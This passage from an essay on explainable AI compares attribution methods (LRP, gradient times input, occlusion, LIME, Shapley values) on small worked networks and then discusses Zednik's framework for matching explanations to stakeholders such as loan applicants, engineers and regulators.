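Inputs that excited neuron $k$ share $\alpha$ times its relevance, in proportion to how much they excited it. Inputs that inhibited it share a negative amount, $-\beta$ times its relevance. Setting $\alpha - \beta = 1$ preserves the total relevance.

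The amount of negative relevance in a heatmap, meaning evidence against the decision, depends heavily on the value the user chooses for $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the digit heatmaps contained none. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, negative relevance made up 5 per cent of the total and fell on visible defects, such as the broken upper loop of an "8". With $\alpha = 3$, it reached 30 per cent and appeared more or less at random. Montavon and colleagues preferred $\alpha = 2$ for the digits, although $\alpha = 1$ had proved more stable for a much deeper image network.

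The setting $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ has a theoretical justification, deep Taylor decomposition. Instead of expanding the whole network around one distant root point, it expands each neuron around a nearby one. Suppose that the relevance of neuron $k$ equals its activation times a positive constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. Then $R_k$ is itself a ReLU function of the layer below. To find a root point, one turns down the inputs that excite the neuron, leaves the inhibiting inputs where they are, and stops when the neuron just switches off. The Taylor terms at that point are

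$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = s_{jk}^+ R_k$$

which is the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The biases must be zero or negative for this to hold. To repeat the step one layer down, the relevance there must also be an activation times a constant, and this is only approximately true. The tutorial argues that the factor barely depends on the activation, because two nested sums dilute the dependence. This is a plausibility argument and gives no bound on the error, which could build up over many layers.

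### The methods on one small network

A network small enough to work by hand shows how far the methods can differ:

- $h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$
- $h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$
- $f = h_1 + 2h_2$

For the input $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, the hidden units are 3 and 1, and the output is 5. Both units are active, so near this input the network computes $3x_1 - x_2$.

The slopes are 3 and −1, so squared gradients give the scores (9, 1). Gradient times input gives (6, −1). LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ first splits the output of 5 into 3 for $h_1$ and 2 for $h_2$. Both inputs contributed positively to $h_1$, so LRP divides its 3 points into 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Only $x_1$ contributed positively to $h_2$, so LRP assigns both of that unit's points to $x_1$. The final scores are (4, 1).

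Gradient times input and LRP both distribute exactly 5 points, but they give $x_2$ scores of opposite sign because they compare the actual input with different reference points. Gradient times input uses a point near zero, where neither feature is present. LRP uses a different reference point for each neuron. For $h_2$ it is (1, 1), found by lowering $x_1$ until the unit switches off while keeping $x_2$ at 1. Since $x_2$ doesn't change, it gets no negative score for inhibiting $h_2$, but it still gets a positive score for exciting $h_1$.

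Squared gradients show which input would affect the output most if it changed slightly. Gradient times input shows how the terms of the local formula add up to 5. LRP with these settings shows which inputs the positive evidence came through. Its +1 for $x_2$ does not mean that $x_2$ raised the output, because setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 5 to 6. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ at $h_2$ instead, that unit passes +4 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$, and the totals become (6, −1). These totals match gradient times input only because of the numbers in this example, but the new setting does cause the change of sign for $x_2$.

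### Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Other methods need only the model's outputs. The simplest is occlusion, which removes one feature at a time and records how much the output falls. In the small network, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 4 and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 1, so the scores are (4, −1). They add up to 3 because each input is removed while the other is still in place.

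Samek and colleagues write LIME, the local linear fit that Lipton criticised for adding little to a gradient, as

$$\min_v \int \left[ f(\xi) - v^\top \xi \right]^2 dp_x(\xi), \qquad R_i = v_i x_i$$

Here $\xi$ stands for the altered inputs, and $p_x$ determines which alterations LIME uses and how often. The user chooses $p_x$, and this choice affects the result. If all the altered inputs lie close to (2, 1), LIME recovers the slopes 3 and −1 and gives (6, −1), the same as gradient times input. If it instead uses the four versions in which each input is either kept or set to zero, and weights them equally, the best fit gives about (5.3, 0.3). The sign of $x_2$'s score has changed again, for the same network and input. For images and text, LIME can also use features other than the model's own inputs, such as whole patches of a picture, which makes the result easier to read.

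Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to a model, one treats the features as players. The value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P| - 1 - |S|)!}{|P|!} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

where $P$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the payoff when only the features in $S$ take part. This is the average change that feature $i$ makes when the features join one by one, taken over every possible order. Suppose that absent features are set to zero. In the small network, if $x_1$ joins first it adds 6 and $x_2$ then adds −1. If $x_2$ joins first it adds 1 and $x_1$ then adds 4. The averages are 5 and 0. The zero for $x_2$ hides the fact that it made a difference in both orders.

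| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 9 | 1 | 10 | Reaction to a tiny change |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1 | 5 | Terms of the local linear formula |
| LRP ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 4 | 1 | 5 | Output traced back through exciting connections |
| Occlusion | 4 | −1 | 3 | Drop when one input becomes zero |
| LIME, close neighbourhood | 6 | −1 | 5 | Terms of a linear model fitted nearby |
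| Shapley value, zero for absent inputs | 5 | 0 | 5 | Average change when the input joins |

Shapley values have the strongest formal argument in their favour. They are the only way of dividing the payoff that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares, and a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing. But the conditions apply to the game, and someone still has to decide which game represents the model. In SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the known features. Suppose that two features always have the same value and the model uses only the first. Knowing either feature is then equally informative, so SHAP's definition gives each half the credit. If absent features are set to zero instead,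 the unused one gets nothing. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses someone's postcode could reach opposite conclusions from these two versions.

The exact calculation covers every subset of the features, and 20 features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP approximates it by sampling subsets and fitting a linear model to the outputs, much as LIME does.

For a linear model without a constant, nearly all of these methods agree. Occlusion, gradient times input, Shapley values with zeros and the plainest form of LRP all give $w_i x_i$. They disagree because of nonlinearity, especially when the effect of one input depends on another. In that case, a single score per feature can't fully describe the effects. Samek and colleagues describe a study by Lundberg and others of mortality in 14,407 people. Age was a strong risk factor, but its effect depended on sex. The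 model predicted a slightly higher risk for women at young ages and a much higher risk for men at about 60, and the difference disappeared in old age. Lundberg and others found this by computing Shapley values for pairs of features, which needs more data and usually takes too long for a deep network.

### Continuity and pixel-flipping

If the methods disagree, we want a way to tell which is better. Nobody has a list of correct explanations to compare them with, because writing one would require already knowing how the network decides. Montavon and colleagues propose two properties that researchers can measure without such a list.

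The first is continuity. If two inputs are nearly the same and the network treats them nearly the same, their explanations should be nearly the same too. The measure is the largest change in explanation relative to the change in input:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|R(x) - R(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

The tutorial tests this on a network that computes the larger of two non-negative numbers. It has three hidden units, and its output is half their sum:

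- $g_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$
- $g_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1)$
- $g_3 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2)$
- $f = \max\big(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 + g_2 + g_3)\big)$

The output is 1 at both (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). Between these points, gradient times input changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), while LRP changes only from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55). The ratio is about 14 for gradient times input and 1.4 for LRP. The first ratio grows without limit as the points get closer to the line where the inputs are equal. Similarly, when Montavon, Samek and Müller moved a handwritten "2" slowly across the image, the scores from sensitivity analysis fluctuated strongly, while those from LRP changed smoothly.

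The smoother explanation of the maximum is not obviously the better one. At (1, 0.9) the output equals $x_1$ and small changes to $x_2$ don't affect it, so the scores (1, 0) describe it fairly. Which input is larger changes abruptly when the two cross, so an accurate explanation might well change abruptly too.

LRP's near-equal split comes from the way this particular network computes the maximum. Another network could compute it as $x_2 + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$. At (1, 0.9), LRP would then assign 0.1 to $x_1$ and 0.9 to $x_2$, giving most of the relevance to the smaller number, even though the two networks give the same output for every pair of non-negative inputs. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that LRP lacks *implementation invariance*, the property that networks computing the same function get the same explanations. Gradient times input has this property wherever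 the gradient exists. LRP's lack of it is especially awkward for the tutorial, because Montavon and colleagues set out to characterise a network's behaviour and leave its inner workings aside. Someone who wants to know how one network reached its output might accept that a different network needs a different explanation.

The second property is selectivity, which they measure by pixel-flipping. They sort the features from most to least relevant, remove them one at a time and plot the output. If the output drops quickly, the features ranked highest do affect it. On the digits, with patches of 4 × 4 pixels turned black at each step, LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ did best, and both LRP and a related backward method did better than sensitivity analysis and gradient times input. In related work on text, Montavon, Samek, Müller and two colleagues removed words by setting the numbers that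 represent them to zero.

Pixel-flipping uses only the order of the features. All six methods in the table above rank $x_1$ first, so they all produce the same curve, from 5 to 1 to 0. The test cannot detect that they give $x_2$ different signs. Pixel-flipping is more informative for a photograph, where the order of thousands of pixels can differ, but it still doesn't test whether the scores are the right size.

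Blacking out squares in an image may also lower the network's output simply because the altered image is unlike anything the network has seen. Montavon, Samek and Müller warn that the result depends partly on how features are removed, and they advise keeping the altered images realistic. In their review, Samek and colleagues filled the gaps with plausible surroundings, but a problem remained. Of the methods they tested, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one, produced the steepest initial drop in output. Yet a picture of a dog still looked almost intact to a person after 10 per cent of its pixels had been removed. The method had found pixels whose removal easily disrupted the network's output, rather than the pattern the network had recognised.

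*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by defining faithfulness with two conditions. First, the scores must predict the effects of the interventions within some tolerance, which is stricter than ranking them correctly. Second, the model must have been trained on such altered inputs, for example on text with some words masked. Most image classifiers in the earlier experiments would probably fail the second condition.

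The tests also help choose the method's settings. If a heatmap is unsatisfactory, the tutorial suggests trying more LRP rules and keeping the one that scores best. The review gives similar advice, using the example of a network that guesses people's ages from photographs. Applying one LRP rule to every layer gave a confusing heatmap, while a mixture of rules gave a clear one, which showed that the network counted baldness as evidence both of infancy and of being over 60. Trying several settings is sensible, but if someone picks the rule by pixel-flipping, a good pixel-flipping score is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. If they pick it because the picture is clear, they may just be choosing the explanation they find easiest to believe.

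### What the later review added

By the time of the review, LRP had more rules, and its developers had a better theory of how it relates to other methods. They proved that the plainest rule, LRP-0, gives exactly the same result as gradient times input in a ReLU network without biases. The rules used in practice depart from LRP-0 to reduce noise. One of them, LRP-γ, increases the positive weights by a user-set factor before dividing the relevance.

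The review also compared the methods on readability and speed. It measured readability by the size of the compressed heatmap file, on the assumption that a picture with less information is easier to take in. For the image network VGG-16, occlusion heatmaps took up about 700 bytes, LRP 1,800 and integrated gradients 5,800. This measure is crude, since a blank picture would score best. The speeds are more useful. LRP produced 204 explanations per second, against 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion, because it needs only one forward and one backward pass. At that rate researchers can explain every image in a large collection and sort the heatmaps into groups, which has helped them find networks that rely on accidental features of their data.

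LRP scores add up to the output, so one can also sum them over regions. In a 2016 paper, Samek and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the box that marks the object in a photograph. Most of it lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas. The tutorial describes a similar comparison of two text classifiers with about the same test error, which found that one relied on a few keywords and the other on regularities in word counts.

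A heatmap shows which pixels are relevant, but the viewer has to guess what about them matters. If a face is highlighted, the reason could be its shape, colour or expression. The tutorial already contained the start of an answer, filtering, in which the user lets only the relevance that passes through chosen neurons continue down to the input. In the small network with $h_1$ and $h_2$, the relevance that passes through $h_1$ gives the inputs (2, 1), and the relevance through $h_2$ gives them (2, 0). The unfiltered heatmap, (4, 1), is the sum of the two.

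The review also suggests stopping LRP at a hidden layer and adding up the scores of a group of neurons that represent some concept. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues developed this idea in 2023 as concept relevance propagation. Such explanations can be much more informative than a heatmap if somebody knows what the neurons represent. LRP does not provide that knowledge, which requires studying the network's internal representations, a task the tutorial had excluded from its aims.

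### Transformers and language models

The early LRP rules suited networks made of weighted sums and ReLU units. Modern language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and exchange information between them by a mechanism called attention. For each token, attention computes weights for the other tokens and uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors called values. Because the attention weights also depend on the input, the network multiplies two quantities that vary with the input, and a rule for fixed weights does not specify how to share relevance between them.

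*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares two solutions. Ameen Ali and colleagues (2022) treat the attention weights as constants and send all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) sends half to the values and half to the attention weights. The second half must then pass back through the softmax, which turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. AttnLRP uses gradient times input for that step, which does not exactly conserve the total relevance.

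Arras and colleagues also show that one can compute either version without special software. The programmer rewrites a few layers so that their outputs stay the same but the software treats parts of them as constants when computing the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the input then gives the LRP scores, and for AttnLRP this is about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as using the existing toolbox. The rewrite also makes it easier to see that LRP explains a simplified copy of the network, which agrees with the original at this input but may react differently when the input changes.

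For their test they used about 29,000 tokenised examples in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The right choice depends on the verb's subject, so they counted how often the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance:

| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, attention constant | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
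| Gradient size | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

Gradient times input did about as badly as chance on GPT-2, while both forms of LRP did well on all three models. Neither form was always better, and on GPT-2 another method, ALTI-Logit, beat both with a score of 0.867. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between model families. They also assume in their benchmark that a model which gets the verb right used the subject to do so. It probably did in most cases, but a model could sometimes get the answer from another word, and then an accurate explanation would score lower.

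In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues found that AttnLRP has an old problem: its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and let each multiplication split its relevance equally. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The researchers built two simplified attention networks that had the same weights and computed the same function, but multiplied in a different order. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

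They also compared both forms of LRP with leave-one-out, which occludes one token at a time. On short film-review sentences, the older version's scores correlated at 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. But a test like pixel-flipping put AttnLRP slightly ahead on the short sentences, so the choice of test can decide which version looks more faithful.

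Leave-one-out is itself a questionable standard. If a function returns the maximum of its inputs, and these are 1 and 0.9, removing the first lowers the output by 0.1 and removing the second changes nothing, so the two effects add up to only a tenth of the output. You and colleagues acknowledge that masking a token may give the model an unfamiliar input, and that BERT was the only full transformer they tested. BERT is small by 2026 standards, as are all the models in the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, the largest of which has about three billion parameters.

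Researchers are still revising the method. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proposes also assigning relevance to token positions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of elementary operations that software keeps for computing gradients, so nobody has to write rules for each new architecture. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) proposes another propagation method, intended to score a model's components efficiently.

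Other papers use relevance scores for a further purpose. *CRANE* (2026) applies LRP to individual neurons in multilingual models to estimate how much each contributes to output in a given language. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP scores while a model is running to reduce false statements in its answers. One can check whether such a purpose was achieved, but a method can reduce errors even if its scores don't correctly describe how the model works.

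*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP to models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. The researchers tried combinations of LRP rules and kept the most faithful one for each architecture. For one model, they judged faithfulness by masking the genes that LRP had ranked, using a ranking from a separate set of cells to guard against one that suits only the cells it came from. The scores still depend on the choice of rules, which the model does not determine, so a biologist who reads them as a list of important genes needs to know which rules produced them.

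## Zednik on fitting explanations to the people who ask

A biologist and a software engineer looking at the same relevance scores usually want to know different things. In his 2019 paper, Zednik sought a standard for judging when a method explains a system, and he thought the standard had to vary with the person asking. He offered "a general-purpose recipe" in the subtitle of an early preprint, but later changed this to "a normative framework". The paper appeared in print in 2021. The preprint's abstract named only David Marr's account of explanation, while the journal abstract refers to accounts of explanation in cognitive science, but the outline of the argument is the same.

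Humphreys defines opacity in terms of the epistemically relevant elements of a process, but he said little about what makes an element relevant. For Zednik, an element is something like a step in the computation or a momentary state of the system, and it is relevant to a person who can cite it to explain another element or the output. Making a system less opaque to someone therefore means finding out which elements that person needs and supplying them. These elements can be magnetised parts of the hardware, strings of binary digits, or a goal that such a string represents. Zednik considers explanations that cite any of these equally legitimate, just as we can explain a person's behaviour by neurons or by beliefs, but he thinks their usefulness depends on who is asking.

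The task is also easier than Humphreys's definition suggests, because Zednik requires people to know only what they need for their role, rather than all the relevant elements, as Humphreys did. A bank clerk could therefore find a system transparent for her purposes while knowing almost nothing about it.

### Six roles around a loan system

The roles come from Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, who also supplied the example of a system that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant. Zednik describes what each person at or around the bank has to know:

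| Role | In the loan example | Something they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The clerk who enters the data and reads the output | The system expects dates of birth as YYYYMMDD |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides on the loan | An output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Which factors contributed to the refusal |
| Data-subject | An earlier applicant whose records trained the system | Which of their personal data the training set contains |
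| Creator | The engineer who builds or maintains the system | Which internal variables connect the inputs to the output |
| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer | Whether the system links a foreign birthplace with high risk |

People can have more than one role and can share a role with others. For a system that recommends treatments, Tomsett and colleagues list both the patient and the medical professionals as executors, though they call this debatable. The doctor acts on the advice, but the patient makes the final decision. Roles can also conflict, as when a lender doesn't want applicants to understand its system well enough to game it.

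### Marr's levels and the four questions

To describe more generally what kinds of knowledge people need, Zednik used three levels of explanation that Marr, a vision researcher, proposed in 1982 for any information-processing system. One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level covers what the machine does and why. It adds, and addition is appropriate because, for example, the bill should not depend on the order in which the customer presents the goods. The *algorithmic* level covers how the machine adds, perhaps by starting with the rightmost digits and carrying. The *implementational* level covers where this happens, in wheels or in circuits.

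The same four questions apply to the loan system. Let $f$ be the function from the system's input variables, such as income and date of birth, to its risk score. Answering a what-question means describing $f$. Answering a why-question means showing that $f$ tracks a regularity in the world, such as the one between people's actual circumstances and their record of repaying loans. Answering a how-question means describing the states between input and output, and answering a where-question means identifying the physical parts that realise those states.

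Zednik assigns what-questions to operators and why-questions to executors, examiners, data-subjects and decision-subjects. Creators mostly ask how and where. He allows exceptions. For example, a person may want to know which country a cloud company stores her data in, and therefore which law applies.

Zednik claims that people with why-questions should be "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned or operates, although talk of black boxes suggests that everyone should try to look inside. For example, an applicant wants to hear that her low income counted against her, and knowing how the software encodes income is of little use to her. Zednik also appeals to ownership, since the applicant owns her data but the company owns the data structures and processes.

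He illustrates this with a famous story that he says is probably apocryphal. A network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. The friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network classified the pictures correctly by using the weather.

The story also exposes a weakness in the idea of looking out. Anyone who studied only the photographs would find two regularities, one in the tanks and one in the weather, and both would fit the network's answers. To find out which one the network tracks, one could test it on photographs of friendly tanks under cloud or run LRP on it. So the answer to a why-question refers to the environment, but people still have to investigate the system to know whether the answer is true.

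### Does a heatmap of a 2 show why the answer was 2?

Heatmaps give detailed answers to what-questions. If the risk score looks too high, the clerk can check the inputs with the highest relevance first, and may find a date of birth in the wrong format. Engineers can use the relevance scores to discard pixels that make no difference. Zednik points out that hackers could also use them to find small changes to the input that would alter the output.

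Zednik argues that a heatmap answers a why-question only if the highlighted elements together look like something people recognise. In his example, taken from the tutorial by Montavon, Samek and Müller, the highlighted pixels resemble a handwritten 2 rather than a 7, and he concludes that the network answered "2" because the image depicts a 2.

The resemblance is weak evidence for this. Suppose the digit is white on black, with black pixels coded as zero. Gradient times input then gives every black pixel a score of zero, and so does LRP's alpha-beta rule if it is applied all the way down to the pixels. All the relevance lands on the white strokes, so the heatmap looks like a 2, or part of one, regardless of what the network has learned, and even if it answered "7". Other rules or pixel codings can put relevance on the background, so a viewer needs to know which rule and coding were used to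 interpret the shape.

A more convincing test would be to compare the heatmaps for "2" and "7" on the same image, then alter the strokes where the heatmaps differ and check whether the answer changes. This would have to be done on many images, because $f'$ is a regularity and can't be established from a single image.

"Because the image depicts a 2" is also ambiguous. Philosophers of action distinguish the reasons that justify an act from the reasons that moved the agent. The fact that the image depicts a 2 justifies the answer "2" even if the network was responding to something else. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, report the criticism that post-hoc methods merely rationalise decisions. The digit example is open to that criticism because the heatmap's resemblance to the right answer is what makes it persuasive.

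Zednik expects a heatmap in the tank case to highlight clouds. It might, but if the network had used the picture's overall brightness, the relevance could be spread over the whole image without highlighting any particular object. He concedes that networks often pick up subtle features that people cannot recognise or name, and that heatmaps are then of limited use. Methods such as LIME may help by simplifying $f$, though he warns that they can also misrepresent it.

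### Feature detectors and how a network works

Creators want to change a system, but they can rarely work out what to change by looking at single weights. Zednik imagines that the loan system has learned categories that roughly match character traits, and that it classes someone who once fell for a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy. An engineer who found that category could adjust its influence on the risk score.

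Zednik calls an internal variable a feature detector if it responds reliably to a feature, few other variables do the same, and it significantly affects the output. His main example is *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a study of image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator, which turns random numbers into pictures, and a second network, which learns to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. The generator is trained to produce pictures that the second network classifies as real.

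Each unit that Bau and colleagues studied produces a small map of activity across the picture. They enlarged this map, marked the area where activity exceeded a threshold, and compared it with the area that a separate model had labelled as a given object:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}$$

with both areas averaged over many pictures. One unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables. If the two areas are equally large, this means they share about half their extent. The tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint, so the unit was probably not just matching a texture.

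A unit could be active wherever there are trees without helping to produce them. The researchers therefore intervened. They forced a set of units $U$ off by setting its activity to zero, giving a picture $x_a$, and on by setting it to a fixed value, giving $x_i$. The average causal effect on an object $c$ is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = E[s_c(x_i)] - E[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $s_c$ records whether the object is present at a location. If trees appeared at 30 per cent of the locations with the units on and at 5 per cent with them off, the effect would be 0.25, before an adjustment for how common trees are.

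Switching off the tree units in pictures of churches removed the trees and left the buildings in place. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), the generator also filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. Bau and colleagues then tried to insert doors by switching on the 20 units most specific to doors. This almost never worked in trees or in the sky, so a unit's effect depends on the rest of the picture. They also found units that caused visual flaws, and switching these off improved the pictures. Zednik wants answers to how-questions to make this sort of repair possible.

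The units fit his definition only loosely. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, so no unit was the only one to respond to them. Bau and colleagues found that objects tended to depend on several units, and that hardly any units in the earliest layer matched an object. Zednik allows for clusters of units, and remarks that "feature generators" is the more accurate term in a generator.

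Zednik thinks feature detectors can sometimes also answer where-questions. If a self-driving car runs its network on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits physically implement the units, finding the unit that detects a feature also locates the physical component. On ordinary processors, finding the unit hardly helps, since software can store it in a different place each time it runs.

### Reading a strategy from a network's activity

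Many networks spread information over a whole layer, so they may have no feature detectors. For such cases, Zednik turns to the work of Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017). In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, they trained small networks to read arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and give the result.

Take (5-((2-3)+7)), which equals −1. A *recursive* strategy works out each bracket separately. It sets the 5 aside, calculates 2 − 3 = −1, adds 7 to get 6, and finally subtracts this from the stored 5. A *cumulative* strategy keeps one running total and flips the signs inside a bracket that follows a minus, so it calculates 5 − 2 + 3 − 7. The number that each strategy is working on after each step is:

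| After reading | Recursive | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| the final brackets | −1 | −1 |

The network's state after the 3 might show which strategy it used, which a correct answer cannot. Hupkes and colleagues trained diagnostic classifiers, small additional models that take the network's hidden activity as input and predict the number a given strategy would hold at that point. The results fitted the cumulative strategy better. Using that strategy would also explain why the networks lost only a little accuracy on expressions longer than those in training.

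Zednik introduces the example with simple recurrent networks, an older design, but the networks that did the task very well in Hupkes and colleagues' study were gated recurrent units, which also learn how much of their previous state to keep.

Diagnostic classifiers can test only hypotheses that someone has already thought of. If the network used a third strategy, the cumulative hypothesis might still fit better than the recursive one. Zednik adds that it is unclear how an engineer could use a classifier's output to change the network, whereas an engineer can switch feature detectors on and off.

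This matters for explanation as well as for repair, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Bau and colleagues make a related point about their generators. Any layer must contain information about every object in the finished picture, since the later layers produce the picture from it. The researchers therefore asked how the layer encodes this information and what happens when someone interferes with it.

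### When nobody can name the features

All these methods work best when people can say what a variable represents. Zednik suggests that explanations may not always need such variables. Cognitive scientists increasingly use mathematical models whose variables have no everyday meaning, and these models can still support predictions and interventions. Researchers in explainable AI might use similar models, and expert witnesses might vouch in court for explanations that lay people cannot follow.

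That could work well for engineers, who need to predict and repair, but less well for the applicant. If she has to take an expert's word for the reasons, her rights may be protected, but she still does not know the relevant elements herself, so the system remains opaque to her by the definition Zednik starts from.

### Scientists as another kind of stakeholder

The six roles do not include scientists who use a model to study something else. In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zednik and Boelsen (2020) say these scientists resemble examiners in caring more about why a model makes its predictions than about how it works. The philosopher Emily Sullivan had argued that the obstacle to scientific understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity. Zednik and Boelsen reply that link uncertainty is a form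 of opacity about why-questions, though they admit that this point is mostly about terminology.

Their main claim is that explanation methods can help scientists find new things to investigate. A heatmap from a model that detects melanoma might highlight a sign of the disease that nobody had noticed. A counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would have changed the output, might suggest a cause. In their hypothetical example, a model predicts less diabetes only when people both lose weight and do not have sleep apnoea. Researchers could then test whether excess weight causes diabetes mainly in people who also have apnoea.

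The pneumonia models show why the test is essential. They had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death, so a counterfactual explanation could have implied that having asthma would improve a patient's chance of survival. Zednik and Boelsen acknowledge that such inferences are insecure, since a model can be wrong about the world. A bank's model is different because the applicant wants to know what the model itself will do.

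They also hope to learn about the brain. Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues (2016) used 118 images of objects to compare a network with human brain recordings. For each layer of the network, and for brain activity at different places and times, they made a table of how differently each pair of images was represented. They then correlated the tables and found that the network's stages matched those of human vision. Zednik and Boelsen treat this as a source of hypotheses about the brain's algorithms, and think the hypothesis in this case is likely to be confirmed. That seems optimistic, because two systems could produce similar tables through different computations. The journal version, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), retains the claim that these methods contribute to research beyond machine learning.

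### Do roles determine what people need to know?

Zednik deliberately ignores differences between people in the same role. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, think role-based schemes leave out too much. A doctor and a patient may both make decisions using a diagnostic model, but they differ in medical knowledge and so probably need different explanations. Needs also change as people get used to a system. And people in different roles can share a goal, since almost everyone, from the developer to the person affected, may want to check for bias.

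Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they want. Knowledge can be formal, practical or personal, and can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the social setting. They divide needs into long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks, and use the scheme to classify 58 papers. Langer, Oster and Speith (2021) also examine what each class of stakeholder wants from an explanation. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) studied industry practitioners in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that interpretability depended on people's roles, but that colleagues also negotiated it with one another.

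The loan example shows the problem. Tomsett and colleagues note that a decision-subject may want to challenge a decision or change her behaviour to get a better score. To challenge the decision, a need Zerilli (2022) also considers, she has to know what counted against her and whether it should have. To improve her score, she has to know what the system would output if, say, she paid off a credit card. This is a what-question, because it is about $f$, and Zednik assigns what-questions to operators.

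Zednik is also inconsistent about examiners, who ask why in his main argument but how in his conclusion. Both seem right. If the application form has no field for birthplace, a regulator may have to find out whether the system has reconstructed it from other data.

In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning’s Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge objects that stakeholder accounts describe only the immediate aim of an explanation. The ultimate aim depends on the setting. In a hospital, it may be to get patients to accept the most reliable treatment. He cites a conference where attendees chose between a human surgeon with a 15 per cent chance of death and an inexplicable robot with a 2 per cent chance, and all but one chose the human. In hiring, the ultimate aim may be to establish who is responsible for a bad decision, and in science it is to understand the phenomenon.

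This is compatible with much of what Zednik says, since a doctor who moves from the ward to the laboratory also changes roles. But it adds another way for an explanation to fail, since it could give the patient exactly the information her role requires and she could still refuse the safer operation.

### Several roles in one chatbot user

The loan system has one task and a clear division of labour. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a symptom is serious types the input, reads the output, makes the decision and is affected by it. She is operator, executor and decision-subject at once, and if her old forum posts were in the training data, she is a data-subject too. Tomsett and colleagues describe a similar case, a driver who plans a route on a phone. But the route planner has only one task, while the chatbot user may ask for help with a spreadsheet a minute later and need to know quite different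 things.

Marr's questions still make sense for language models, but why-questions become much harder to answer. The loan system has an obvious candidate for $f'$. A language model's answer to a medical question, however, might follow a regularity in medicine, in how people write on health forums, or in the kinds of answers that earned approval during training. A heatmap over the user's words could look the same in all three cases. If the user asks for the capital of France, the heatmap may highlight "capital" and "France", but the model learned the connection to Paris from text that is not in the prompt.

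The role of creator is also split between companies with different access to the model. A company that trains a language model can search it for feature detectors. A firm that builds a medical service on the model has access only to its inputs and outputs, so it cannot do this, even though it too has to repair the service when it fails.

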